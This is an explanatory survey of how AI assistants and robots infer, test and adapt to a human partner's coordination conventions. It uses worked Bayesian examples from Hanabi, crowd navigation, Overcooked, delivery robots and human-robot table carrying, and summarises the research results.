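Suppose a Hanabi partner follows either convention A or convention B, and the assistant considers them equally likely. The partner gives a hint that a follower of A would give with probability 0.9 in this position and a follower of B with probability 0.3. The belief in A becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 would have had the same effect. A second hint of this kind triples the odds again, from 3:1 to 9:1, which raises the belief to 0.9.

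Under A, the hint means that a certain card is ready to play. The stakes are the same as with the partner who tossed a coin to decide on hints. Relying on the hint gains 1 point if the partner follows A and loses 2 if they don't, while a harmless discard is worth 0. If the assistant gives probability $p$ to the partner following A, relying on the hint is worth $3p - 2$ points on average, so it again beats discarding only when $p$ is above 2/3. At even odds the assistant should discard. After one hint, relying on it is worth 0.25 points on average, and after two, 0.7.

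Many planners take a shortcut and act as if the most likely convention were certain, which in this example lowers the threshold for relying on A from 2/3 to 1/2. This matters when the evidence conflicts. Suppose two hints typical of A have put the odds at 9:1 in its favor, and the partner then makes a move that has probability 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. The odds fall to 9:7, so the probability of A is about 0.56. A planner that takes the shortcut still relies on A and loses 0.31 points on average, while one that weighs both conventions by their probability discards.

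The problem is worse if the assistant can also rely on B, for the same gain and loss. Discarding is then the best choice whenever the assistant's belief in A is between 1/3 and 2/3, but the shortcut planner never discards, because discarding is never the best choice for someone who is certain of either convention.

With enough evidence, one convention becomes almost certain, and the two planners make the same choices. The shortcut therefore does the most harm in the first minutes with a new person.

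### When is a probe worth its cost?

An assistant can sometimes act to get better evidence. A robot cook might leave an onion on the counter to see whether the person picks it up. To judge how useful such a test would be, the assistant has to work out what it would believe and do after each possible response.

In the Hanabi example, let the probe draw out one more response with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. At even odds, the response typical of A comes 60% of the time. It raises the belief to 0.75, where relying on A is worth 0.25. After any other response the assistant discards. The probe is therefore worth $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ points, and the assistant should pay no more than that for it. The same sum at other beliefs gives:

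| Belief in A | Best expected score now | Expected score after one more response | Value of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

One more response is most useful when the assistant's belief in A is 0.75, because a surprising response would stop it from making a risky play. At 0.125, another response is of no use, because even one typical of A would leave the belief well below 2/3.

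These values are for a single decision. If the same choice will come up ten times with no other evidence in between, a probe at even odds is worth up to 1.5 points. A probe is worth much less if the person is about to reveal their convention anyway.

A planner that acts on the most likely convention assigns no value to actions that would test which convention the human is using, because it treats its guess as certain. Averaging over the possible conventions, weighted by their probability, doesn't fix this on its own. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's planner simulates the partner's reactions many moves ahead, but it uses its current belief at every simulated step, so it doesn't count the value of anything it would learn along the way.

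### Passing on the left or on the right

Robots that move among people must make this kind of inference quickly. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, simulated a robot and two people whose paths cross in an open space. Each wants to reach a goal with little effort, at low speed and without a collision. The robot has this information about the others but still can't predict what they will do, because the problem has several equilibria. The researchers found eight kinds. In two, all three move around each other like cars on a roundabout, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The other six are the possible orders in which the three can cross one after another.

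The robot starts with 50 random guesses about how everyone will move, and a solver uses each guess to find a nearby equilibrium. Every tenth of a second, the robot compares the people's positions with the positions each equilibrium predicted. It gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well, merges any that have become the same, and follows its own part of the equilibrium with the highest weight.

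Over 100 simulations, this robot lowered the average cost for all three travellers compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. It also better predicted the middle of each journey, which is the part that matters because the robot already knew everyone's starting point and destination.

The comparison favours the robot's method, and no people took part. The simulated people followed equilibria from the same solver that the robot used, so the right answer was nearly always on its list. The robot could keep up in real time with three travellers, but with five it needed 3.2 seconds per planning step on average.

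Peters and colleagues acknowledge that planning with only the most likely equilibrium is a weakness of their planner. They didn't plan with the average strategy because an average of several equilibria is usually something no person would do. For example, if a walker will pass the robot on either the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs straight into the robot. The method in the formula above avoids this problem by averaging the *value* of each robot action over the possible strategies, but the robot must then evaluate every action against every strategy. They considered that difficult here and left it for later.

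Self-driving cars have used simpler versions of the idea. According to Peters and colleagues, planners that infer how another driver behaves do significantly better, but they typically rely on highly simplified models of driving.

### Identifying a partner in Hanabi

Hanabi makes the inference harder because the assistant knows neither its own cards nor its partner's convention. It needs to know one to infer the other from a hint such as "red".

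Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, dealt with this by Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that guesses one unknown at a time. Their agent has a list of policies and takes two steps after each of its partner's moves:

1. It assumes that the partner follows the policy it currently favours, and draws a hand for itself that would explain the move.
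2. It assumes that it really holds that hand, and draws a policy that would explain the move.

The assistant counts how often it has drawn each policy and plays the one drawn most often so far, assuming that each policy works well with a copy of itself. It also deletes any policy that would almost never have produced the partner's move.

The researchers used seven policies, three from trained agents and four from hand-written bots. An agent that stuck to one of the seven regardless of its partner averaged 7.8 points across all the pairings. An agent that adapted to its partner within a single game averaged 18.1, close to the 19.7 that the seven average with their own copies. When the researchers took the partner's policy off the list, the adapting agent's average fell to 11.6.

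An assistant has to tell two conventions apart only if they call for different actions. The agent mostly confused two of the bots, Holmesbot and Valuebot, with each other, and this usually did no harm. The two score about 17.5 points together, more than Holmesbot scores with a copy of itself.

This planner also uses the shortcut. It responds to the leading policy the same way whether the tally is 10 to 9 or 19 to 0. Its partners were also all programs rather than people, and each kept one policy throughout.

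### The person who takes the longer route

Both methods need a list of policies. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) replaces the list with a general assumption about how people fall short of the best policy.

The standard assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that people make random mistakes and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The probability of a course of action $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that is given the person's only goal, getting to work, still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent and the four trips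 along route A as separate unlikely mistakes.

Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$. The person's policy may be somewhat inefficient, but they keep it, so what they did yesterday is evidence about what they will do today.

Some invented numbers show how fast this works. Suppose that 70% of people have a habit of taking route B, 20% route A and 10% route C. They follow the habit on 90% of days and take each of the other routes on 5%. After a single day on route A, the probability that A is this person's habit goes from 20% to

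$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%.$$

After four days it is practically certain.

A kitchen in *Overcooked* allows far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to produce them. It takes a string of random numbers along with the state of the kitchen, and each string gives a different policy. The training rewards the network for producing policies that score well and differ from each other. The researchers then had 50,000 of these policies play the game and trained a second network to predict each player's next action from everything that player had done so far. To predict well, the second network has to pick up on the player's habits, though it never calculates a belief explicitly.

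The predictions were tested on recordings that Carroll and colleagues had made of people playing in three kitchens. The new model predicted people nearly as well as a behaviour clone did, although it had learned only from the rules and the scoring, with no data from human games before the one it was predicting. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

That last comparison makes the new model look somewhat better than it is. In most time steps the people in the recordings did nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting this. Even a model based on completely random policies, which used no information about the scoring, rivalled the clone until the researchers left those steps out. On the remaining steps, Boltzmann rationality looked better than before but was still less accurate than the new model, which was slightly less accurate than the clone.

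To test collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained assistants with partners drawn from each model, then paired them with a human proxy rather than real people. Assistants that had practised with the new model's policies did better in all three kitchens than those that had practised with a Boltzmann-rational partner, and nearly as well as the one that had practised with a clone. But an assistant that could remember its partner's earlier actions did about as well as one that couldn't. So the improvement seems to come from better practice partners, and the experiment gives little evidence that recognising a person's habits during the game helps. The researchers suspect that assistants with memory are just hard to train.

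How consistently people act also affects how much an assistant should learn from repeated actions. In the Hanabi example, the second hint raised the belief in A from 0.75 to 0.9 because the calculation treated it as a new choice. Suppose instead that 90% of A's followers always give that hint in that position, and 30% of B's followers always do. The first hint still raises the belief to 0.75, but the second adds nothing because anyone who gave the first was certain to repeat it. An assistant that ignores people's habits will become too sure of their convention and underestimate how likely they are to repeat an action.

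### When the person changes convention

People don't always keep to one policy. In the shelf task with the 3-newton robot, most participants changed how they took objects within eight handovers. Multiplying probabilities works badly in that case, because a convention that fitted poorly for ten rounds may need about ten good rounds to recover. A convention whose probability has reached zero never recovers, as with a hand that SPARTA has ruled out.

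Albrecht and Ramamoorthy score each type by a weighted *sum* of the probabilities it gave to recent actions. A type that gave one of those actions zero probability loses credit only for that round. In their experiment with people, the weights fell to zero after six rounds, so older actions didn't count.

However, the belief can no longer become very strong. If the partner keeps giving the hint from the earlier example, the sums for A and B stay in the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, so the belief in A stays at 0.75 however many hints there are. Another option, which Peters and colleagues suggest for future work, is to keep multiplying but allow for a change of convention at every step. With a 5% chance of a switch between two conventions, a belief of 0.9 falls to 0.86 before the next observation.

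Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried their method on 427 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012. Each visitor played 20 rounds of a simple game against it and 20 against an algorithm that learned how often they chose each move. Against the 241 people who played Rock-Paper-Scissors, the method had a winning rate of 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the other algorithm, apparently because it detected changes in their strategy sooner.

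The other 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. In over 28% of these matches, the method and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the other algorithm. The method and the other algorithm earned about the same, so the extra cooperation seems to have benefited mainly the visitors.

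By the method's estimate, people changed strategy every 2.5 rounds in Rock-Paper-Scissors and every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These figures are hard to trust because, if none of the listed types describes a person well, the type rated most likely will keep changing even when the person's strategy doesn't. Also, neither game is much like helping someone.

A person may also change convention *because* the assistant does. Boutilier worked through this in 1996 with two agents who must both go left or both go right. If the first goes left and the second goes right, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch and fail to coordinate again. Each has now seen the other make each move once, so both choose at random and have a one-in-two chance of coordinating. The chance that they are still uncoordinated halves every two rounds.

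The agents can get stuck for much longer when they are unsure what the other one did. In one version, they see only where each of them ended up, and a move sometimes takes an agent to the wrong side. The counts change by fractions and never come out exactly even, so both agents keep switching until one of them happens to go the wrong way. The more reliable the moves are, the longer this takes.

Boutilier proposed that both agents rule out conventions using only what both can see. If both end up on the left, "both go left" is the better explanation. Each agent knows that the other can work this out too, so they go left from then on, even if both had meant to go right. This remedy works quickly, but only if both agents use it, and a person has never agreed to do that.

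### Adapting from the last few games

Recent methods train a network to map a partner's past behaviour directly to a good response, without an explicit list or belief. The Coordination Transformer in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of network as a language model. It can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without further training, and here the examples are the last five games with the current partner.

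To train the transformer, the researchers made 36 partners with hidden preferences, using the method that Yu and colleagues had applied to cooks who dislike onions, and trained a best response to each one. The transformer then saw several games between a partner and its best response, plus a situation from elsewhere in the data, and had to predict what the best response would do there. With an unfamiliar partner, the transformer starts with no examples and adds each game as an example when the game ends.

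Across five *Overcooked* kitchens with simulated partners, it averaged 68.8 points, while the best alternative averaged 56.3. It kept improving for about 15 games. Its advantage was largest where the cooks depended on each other. In the basic version of Coordination Ring, it did no better than a single agent trained with many partners. In a small football game with two unfamiliar teammates, it scored 2.5 goals per game, compared with 2.0 for the next best method.

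PACE, one of the weaker alternatives, tries to identify which of its training partners a new partner most resembles. It averaged only 36.0 points in the kitchens. This may be because it has trouble with partners who don't resemble any it trained with, though Wang and colleagues also blame unstable training.

The researchers then had 36 people play eight rounds in Coordination Ring with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which:

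| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a varied population | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Copy of the best responses | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with partners who had hidden preferences | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The reason for this clear preference is uncertain. The top two agents' scores overlap within the reported margins, and their adaptivity ratings are almost the same. In 144 written comments, people mentioned the transformer adapting to them only nine times, though that was more than for any other agent. Eight rounds may also have been too few for it to adapt fully, if people resemble the simulated partners.

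Wang and colleagues also suddenly switched the transformer between two simulated partners with different preferences, and it took one to six games to return to its usual score. It did worse when given more than five past games, probably because the older ones no longer described the partner. Six games is quick for a learning system, but a person who had changed their mind would get poor help for up to six games.

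### Probing a partner who can adapt

All of these assistants follow the person's lead, which is a waste if the person has settled on a poor convention and would happily switch. ConventionPlay (Sriraman et al., October 2026) trains an assistant to find out whether its partner can use a better convention.

The training has three levels. Agents at the first level each know one convention. To find out which of them share a convention, the researchers pair them all up and group those that succeed with the same partners. Agents at the second level can adapt, but only among a limited set of conventions. The assistant, at the third level, trains with both kinds. It can't tell at first whether a partner can adapt, so it learns to try a better convention for a while and adopt the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

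The researchers tested the assistant in three games. In the first, two players choose matching actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, called Task-Relay, they divide the steps of a manufacturing job. The researchers report that when some conventions earned more points than others, the assistant's scores with flexible partners were 10–50% higher than those of earlier methods, and its scores with rigid partners were 0–5% lower. The gap with rigid partners was larger in one version of Task-Relay, where the assistant scored 74.3 out of 100 and the best alternative scored 81.3.

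Task-Relay also showed that two partners can do badly when both try to adapt. Most of the earlier agents did very badly there with flexible partners, because the agent and its partner each waited for the other to commit and neither did.

In the matching game, most of the other agents settled on a rigid partner's convention within one to three rounds. The ConventionPlay assistant held out for three to six. Whether that makes sense depends on how long the partnership will last. Suppose that the current convention earns $v$ per round and a better one would earn $V$, that the partner can switch with probability $q$, and that the assistant has to probe for $k$ of the $n$ rounds, earning nothing meanwhile. Probing pays off if

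$$q\,(n - k)(V - v) > k\,v.$$

If the better convention earns twice the reward, four rounds of probing are worthwhile in a 20-round game when $q$ is above 25%, but never in an eight-round game.

The assistant learns an estimate of $q$ during training rather than calculating it, and the mix of rigid and flexible training partners acts as its prior. In a separate test of how much the mix matters, most of the training partners followed a few common conventions, and giving every convention equal weight raised the score by up to 40%. But the test partners were also spread evenly over the conventions, and people probably aren't.

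Nobody has tested ConventionPlay with people. A simulated partner responds to a probe by switching conventions or carrying on as before, but a person who watches the assistant make the wrong move four times in a row may decide it is broken and do the job alone.

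## What should an assistant do when the human fits no convention it knows?

An assistant that considers only a list of conventions divides all of its belief among them, even when the person follows none of them. Ordinary updating can then make the assistant almost certain of a policy that the person doesn't follow.

Suppose a delivery robot keeps meeting the same person at a junction and considers two policies for them. Under the first, the person turns left with probability 0.9, and under the second with probability 0.2. In fact they turn left half the time. After ten meetings, the robot has seen five left turns and five right turns. If it started with equal priors, its belief in the second policy is now

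$$\frac{0.2^5 \times 0.8^5}{0.2^5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.9^5 \times 0.1^5} \approx 0.95.$$

The assistant favors the second policy because it predicts the human's turns less badly than the first. The first policy gave each right turn a probability of only 0.1, so five right turns almost rule it out. The second gave each left turn a probability of 0.2, which is also too low but counts against it less. Ten more meetings with the same split raise the assistant's belief in the second policy to 99.7%.

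Suppose the robot gains 1 point if it plans for the correct turning, loses 2 if it plans for the wrong one, and gets 0 if it stops. It now assigns probability 0.76 to the person going right, so planning for that appears to gain 0.29 points on average, when it actually loses half a point.

### Belief settles on the least bad policy

The same thing happens in general. As *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows, belief concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the person takes action $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and a hypothesis gives it probability $q(x)$, the divergence is

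$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is about 0.51 for the first policy and 0.22 for the second, so the odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.51-0.22}$, or about 4/3, in a typical meeting. They reach nearly 18 to 1 after ten meetings.

Berk was the first to study this, in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin give examples of why the result needs its conditions in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013). They deal mainly with independent observations, but a person's next move usually depends on their last one and on what the assistant did.

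A robot can also come to believe strongly in one hypothesis when it is no better than another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case with two equally wrong hypotheses. If the robot's two policies were "left with probability 0.8" and "left with probability 0.2", they would be equally wrong about a person who turns left half the time. But 55 left turns in 100, which is well within chance, would put the odds at $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of the first.

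The robot's 95% is still informative. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that updating remains a reasonable way to weigh hypotheses by how well they predicted the data, even if none is true. But it is a mistake to treat the 95% as the probability that the person really follows the policy.

A planner can also get stuck in this state. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes lists of policies that lead a planner into an endless cycle while it believes it is choosing the correct actions. Suppose it has to match its partner's moves and knows only one policy, which alternates between right and left, starting with right. If the partner also alternates but starts with left, the planner will be wrong on every turn and have no other policy to switch to.

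### Testing the favourite

The robot can test the leading policy by comparing it with the data instead of with rival policies. Someone who turned left with probability 0.2 would do so at least five times in ten only about 3% of the time, and at least ten times in twenty only about 0.3% of the time. So the evidence against the policy gets stronger even as the robot's belief in it rises from 95% to 99.7%.

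*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) extends this check to policies whose probabilities change from turn to turn. The program scores how well the partner's actions match the probabilities predicted by a hypothesised policy, then samples simulated actions from that policy and scores those too. If the partner's score would be very unusual for someone following the policy, the program rejects the policy. The assistant can then look for another explanation or switch to a default plan.

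In simulations with partners who chose at random, using probabilities that changed every turn, the test was often close to 100% accurate with suitable scoring rules. It was less accurate with partners who reacted to the assistant. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because a partner's policy can include reactions to actions the assistant never takes. Accuracy improved when the assistant acted at random, which exposed more of the partner's policy, but this would annoy a person who wanted help. The simulations also lasted 10,000 steps, far longer than most people would tolerate a confused assistant.

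### Widening the forecast

A robot moving near people can't wait for thousands of observations. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a robot adjust how much it trusts its model after every step a person takes. The robot assumes that the person, in position $x$, makes movement $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

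Here $Q(x,u)$ measures how well the movement serves the goal that the robot attributes to the person. This is the Boltzmann model from the walk to work, where $\beta$ described how reliably a person chooses well. Fisac and colleagues instead treat $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks round a puddle that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, but the model predicts their movement badly.

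The robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of $\beta$. After each movement it sees, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using $P(u \mid x; \beta)$ as the likelihood of that movement.

To see how quickly the robot's belief can change, suppose that a step towards the goal has a $Q$ of 0, a step sideways −1 and a step back −2, and that $\beta$ is either 10 or 0.05. With $\beta = 10$, the robot is almost certain that the human will step towards the goal. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives each of the three steps a probability of about a third. If the robot starts with even odds on the two values, one step towards the goal raises its belief in $\beta = 10$ to 74%. One step sideways would instead cut that belief to about 0.01%, and the robot's forecast would spread out in all directions.

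Between observations, the robot shifts its belief back towards even odds, so older steps count for less. It forecasts where the person might be at each future moment and rejects any point on its own path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed them with a simulated quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two others that kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10:

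- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept further away from them and also reached its destination sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept a similar distance, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

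Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people near the spill. This may be because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one spot, including the spots next to the person.

The walkers were replayed recordings, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react to the robot. The robot also treats the risk at the riskiest moment on its path as the risk of the whole path, which is optimistic, though frequent replanning helps.

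In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) note that robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people. Their faster version simulates many walkers in parallel on a graphics processor, each with its own goal and value of $\beta$. It makes 125 forecasts per second, and they tested it with a real robot among several people.

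Unlike the fixed 5% of randomness in the Hanabi example, $\beta$ changes with the person's behavior. But low confidence only makes the forecast vaguer. If the delivery robot adds a third policy, "tosses a coin", with the same prior as the others, it will assign that policy a 90% probability after the ten meetings. That is correct for this person, but the robot would also reach 90% for someone who strictly alternated between left and right, even though that person is perfectly predictable. It would avoid getting in their way but still couldn't help them.

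### When a correction makes no sense

People sometimes push a robot to show it what they want. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carrying a cup learns from such pushes. Its model includes a few things a person might care about, such as keeping the cup close to the table. If the person instead wants the cup upright, and the model doesn't include tilt, an ordinary learner will interpret every twist of the cup as a preference about its height.

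To notice this, the robot compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, so the two pushes are similar and $\hat{\beta}$ is high. Someone who twists the cup uses a lot of force for a small change in height, so $\hat{\beta}$ is low and the robot learns little from the push.

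Twelve people tried this cautious robot and one that learned equally from every push. When the robots lacked the relevant feature, the cautious one ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour ($p = 0.001$), and when they had it, there was no difference. People's ratings of how well each robot understood them didn't differ significantly. Ignoring a confusing correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't fix the problem the person was correcting, such as a tilted cup.

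The robot can also find a false explanation. In a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their body, a goal that was not on the robot's list of possible motives. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed away from a laptop, and protecting the laptop was on the list. The robot confidently concluded that this was those people's goal. A longer list makes such coincidences more likely, and only more varied input can reveal them.

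Newer systems can add goals to their list during the task. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model proposes goals such as "open the oven". The robot helps once a goal's estimated probability exceeds 0.8, and each goal's probability is capped at 0.95. If the person steers against the movement required by every proposed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the rejection into account when it proposes new goals.

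That last check is necessary because a high belief isn't enough, as the delivery robot's 95% shows. But the check is lenient, because the robot withdraws only if the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal. Someone steering at 80 degrees to one of those movements would still count as roughly agreeing.

Other systems treat unexpected behaviour as a switch to another goal, as the robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) does. The robot needs a complete list of goals, because gaps in such a list can lead a system to infer switches that never happened. This may have occurred in the Rock-Paper-Scissors games.

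### Play safe, wait, ask or hand over

Once an assistant detects that it doesn't understand the person, it can choose an action that is acceptable under many policies. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a maximin plan, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In the light-switch game, removing the wall is such a plan, but it gives up half the points a shared signal could earn. Maximin can also be too pessimistic for a cooperative task, because it prepares for a partner who does the most damaging thing possible, which few partners want to do.

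Waiting delays the task, and it helps only if the person does something informative meanwhile. It failed in the handovers where the person and the robot each waited for the other to act. Standing still can also be dangerous, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over (*Physical AI*, 2026).

Asking can resolve the confusion directly, but it interrupts the person. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that asks a question when

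$$-\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g) > C(t)\ln n.$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's belief over $n$ possible goals, which measures how uncertain it is about the goal. $C(t)$ is the penalty for interrupting, which jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. In 967 simulated meals, the robot made 4.90 mistakes per meal when it asked no questions. With about two questions per meal, it made 4.10 or 3.12, depending on the size of its language model. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes.

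This rule works well when the assistant is unsure which of its listed goals the person has, but it can miss that the person's goal isn't on the list. When a person fits neither policy, the delivery robot's entropy is 30% of the maximum after ten meetings and 3% after twenty, so the robot becomes less likely to ask the longer it watches. Ghose and colleagues reduce this risk by letting a language model add goals as the meal goes on. A test of fit, such as checking whether $\beta$ is low under every hypothesis, would be a more reliable way to decide when to ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest using it this way when a person and a robot share a task.

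An assistant that hands over control leaves the person to do the work. When a task was unfamiliar to the robot in Fu and colleagues' study, people had to steer it through the whole first attempt. The robot learned from their steering, and by the third attempt every trial succeeded. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives, including one system that, in their words, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) mentions an earlier robot, SARI, that also returns control when the person attempts something unfamiliar.

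This works well with a joystick because the person is already steering, but someone who isn't steering needs time to take over. If a robot is 2 metres from an obstacle and moving at 1 metre per second, a person who needs 5 seconds to respond can help only if the robot first slows down or stops by itself. *Physical AI* therefore recommends limiting the delay and giving the robot a safe way to wait.

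Designers can combine these responses. The robot in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) first stops safely, then backs up to a position where it had acceptable options, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. The paper also recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it needs each step, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly isn't much use.

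### The freezing robot problem

When a robot is moving through a crowd and its surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

A robot is more likely to freeze in place when it forecasts a wide range of human movements. Suppose it accepts at most a 1% risk of collision, and ten people each have a 0.5% chance of stepping into its path. If they move independently, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, so the robot rejects the path. If every other path is also too risky, the robot doesn't move.

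Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it predicts everyone's path perfectly, so predicting each person more precisely is not always enough. If a group comes down a corridor shoulder to shoulder, a robot that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, although the people would make room if it kept going. Evasive action can also be dangerous, and one robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

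Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the people and the robot together, assuming that everyone helps to avoid a collision. He tested several planners over 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. At densities of nearly one person per square metre, the version that also allowed for several possible destinations performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version.

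In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) had a robot predict where it might freeze or get in people's way and steer around that area. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult tests.

The cafeteria planner avoids freezing by also assuming that people will try not to be hit. Adding this assumption is reasonable even when the robot's model of people has proved unreliable, because it holds under far more policies than a guess about where someone is going. It can still fail, for example with someone who is looking at their phone and hasn't noticed the robot.

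## Can the human and the assistant reach an agreement while they work?

An assistant that doesn't recognise a person's convention may still be able to agree on one with them. In an agreement, either partner can reject a proposal, and each has some sign that the other has accepted it. This differs from inferring a convention, where the assistant works out what the person is doing and the person need not notice, and from teaching one, where one partner gets the other to change.

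By that test, a person who merely gets used to a robot hasn't agreed to anything. They may still share a convention with it, since Lewis's definition doesn't require a promise. The difference matters when something changes. Someone who has agreed to pull hard on whatever the robot hands over knows there is an arrangement and can ask to change it. If pulling hard is only a habit, they may not learn there is an arrangement until an update lowers the force threshold and a cup falls.

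### A robot that leads or yields

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward-facing sensor can then detect the exit, but an inexperienced person may not know this. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

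The robot assumes that each person has an adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that they switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement. It considers five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and starts with equal belief in each. If the person has seen the robot's choice and still insists on their own, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\alpha) \propto (1 - \alpha)\,b(\alpha).$$

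The chance that the person will switch next time starts at 50%. It falls to 25% after one refusal and about 17% after two.

Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on what the better direction is worth. In a later simulation, the same group used 20 points for the better direction and 15 for the other, with rewards shrinking by 10% per turn. Suppose, for simplicity, that one joint turn finishes the job, and that the person will switch with probability $m$. Yielding now earns 15. Insisting once more and then yielding earns

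$$20m + 0.9 \times 15\,(1 - m) = 13.5 + 6.5m,$$

which is more than 15 if $m$ is above 23%. The robot should therefore insist after the first refusal and yield after the second. The real planner works this out over the whole task, and with a simulated person who never adapts, it also gave way after two steps.

The researchers tested the robot online with 69 people, who watched videos and clicked buttons to turn the table. They nudged people towards the worse direction and excluded anyone who chose the robot's direction at the start. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them ($p = 0.036$).

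A third robot never yielded. Everyone who worked with it eventually turned the table its way, without any agreement, because nothing else would finish the task. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than this one ($p = 0.048$), but their satisfaction with the two didn't differ significantly. The trust measure was a single statement rated on a five-point scale after a short online task.

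People could refuse the adaptive robot, so the 57% who switched came closer to agreeing. But the robot gave no reason for its preference, and some of them may have switched just to end the stalemate.

In two follow-up experiments, most people who had held out against a robot that yields kept holding out. When 43 people repeated the table task, those who had held out came to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched later. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

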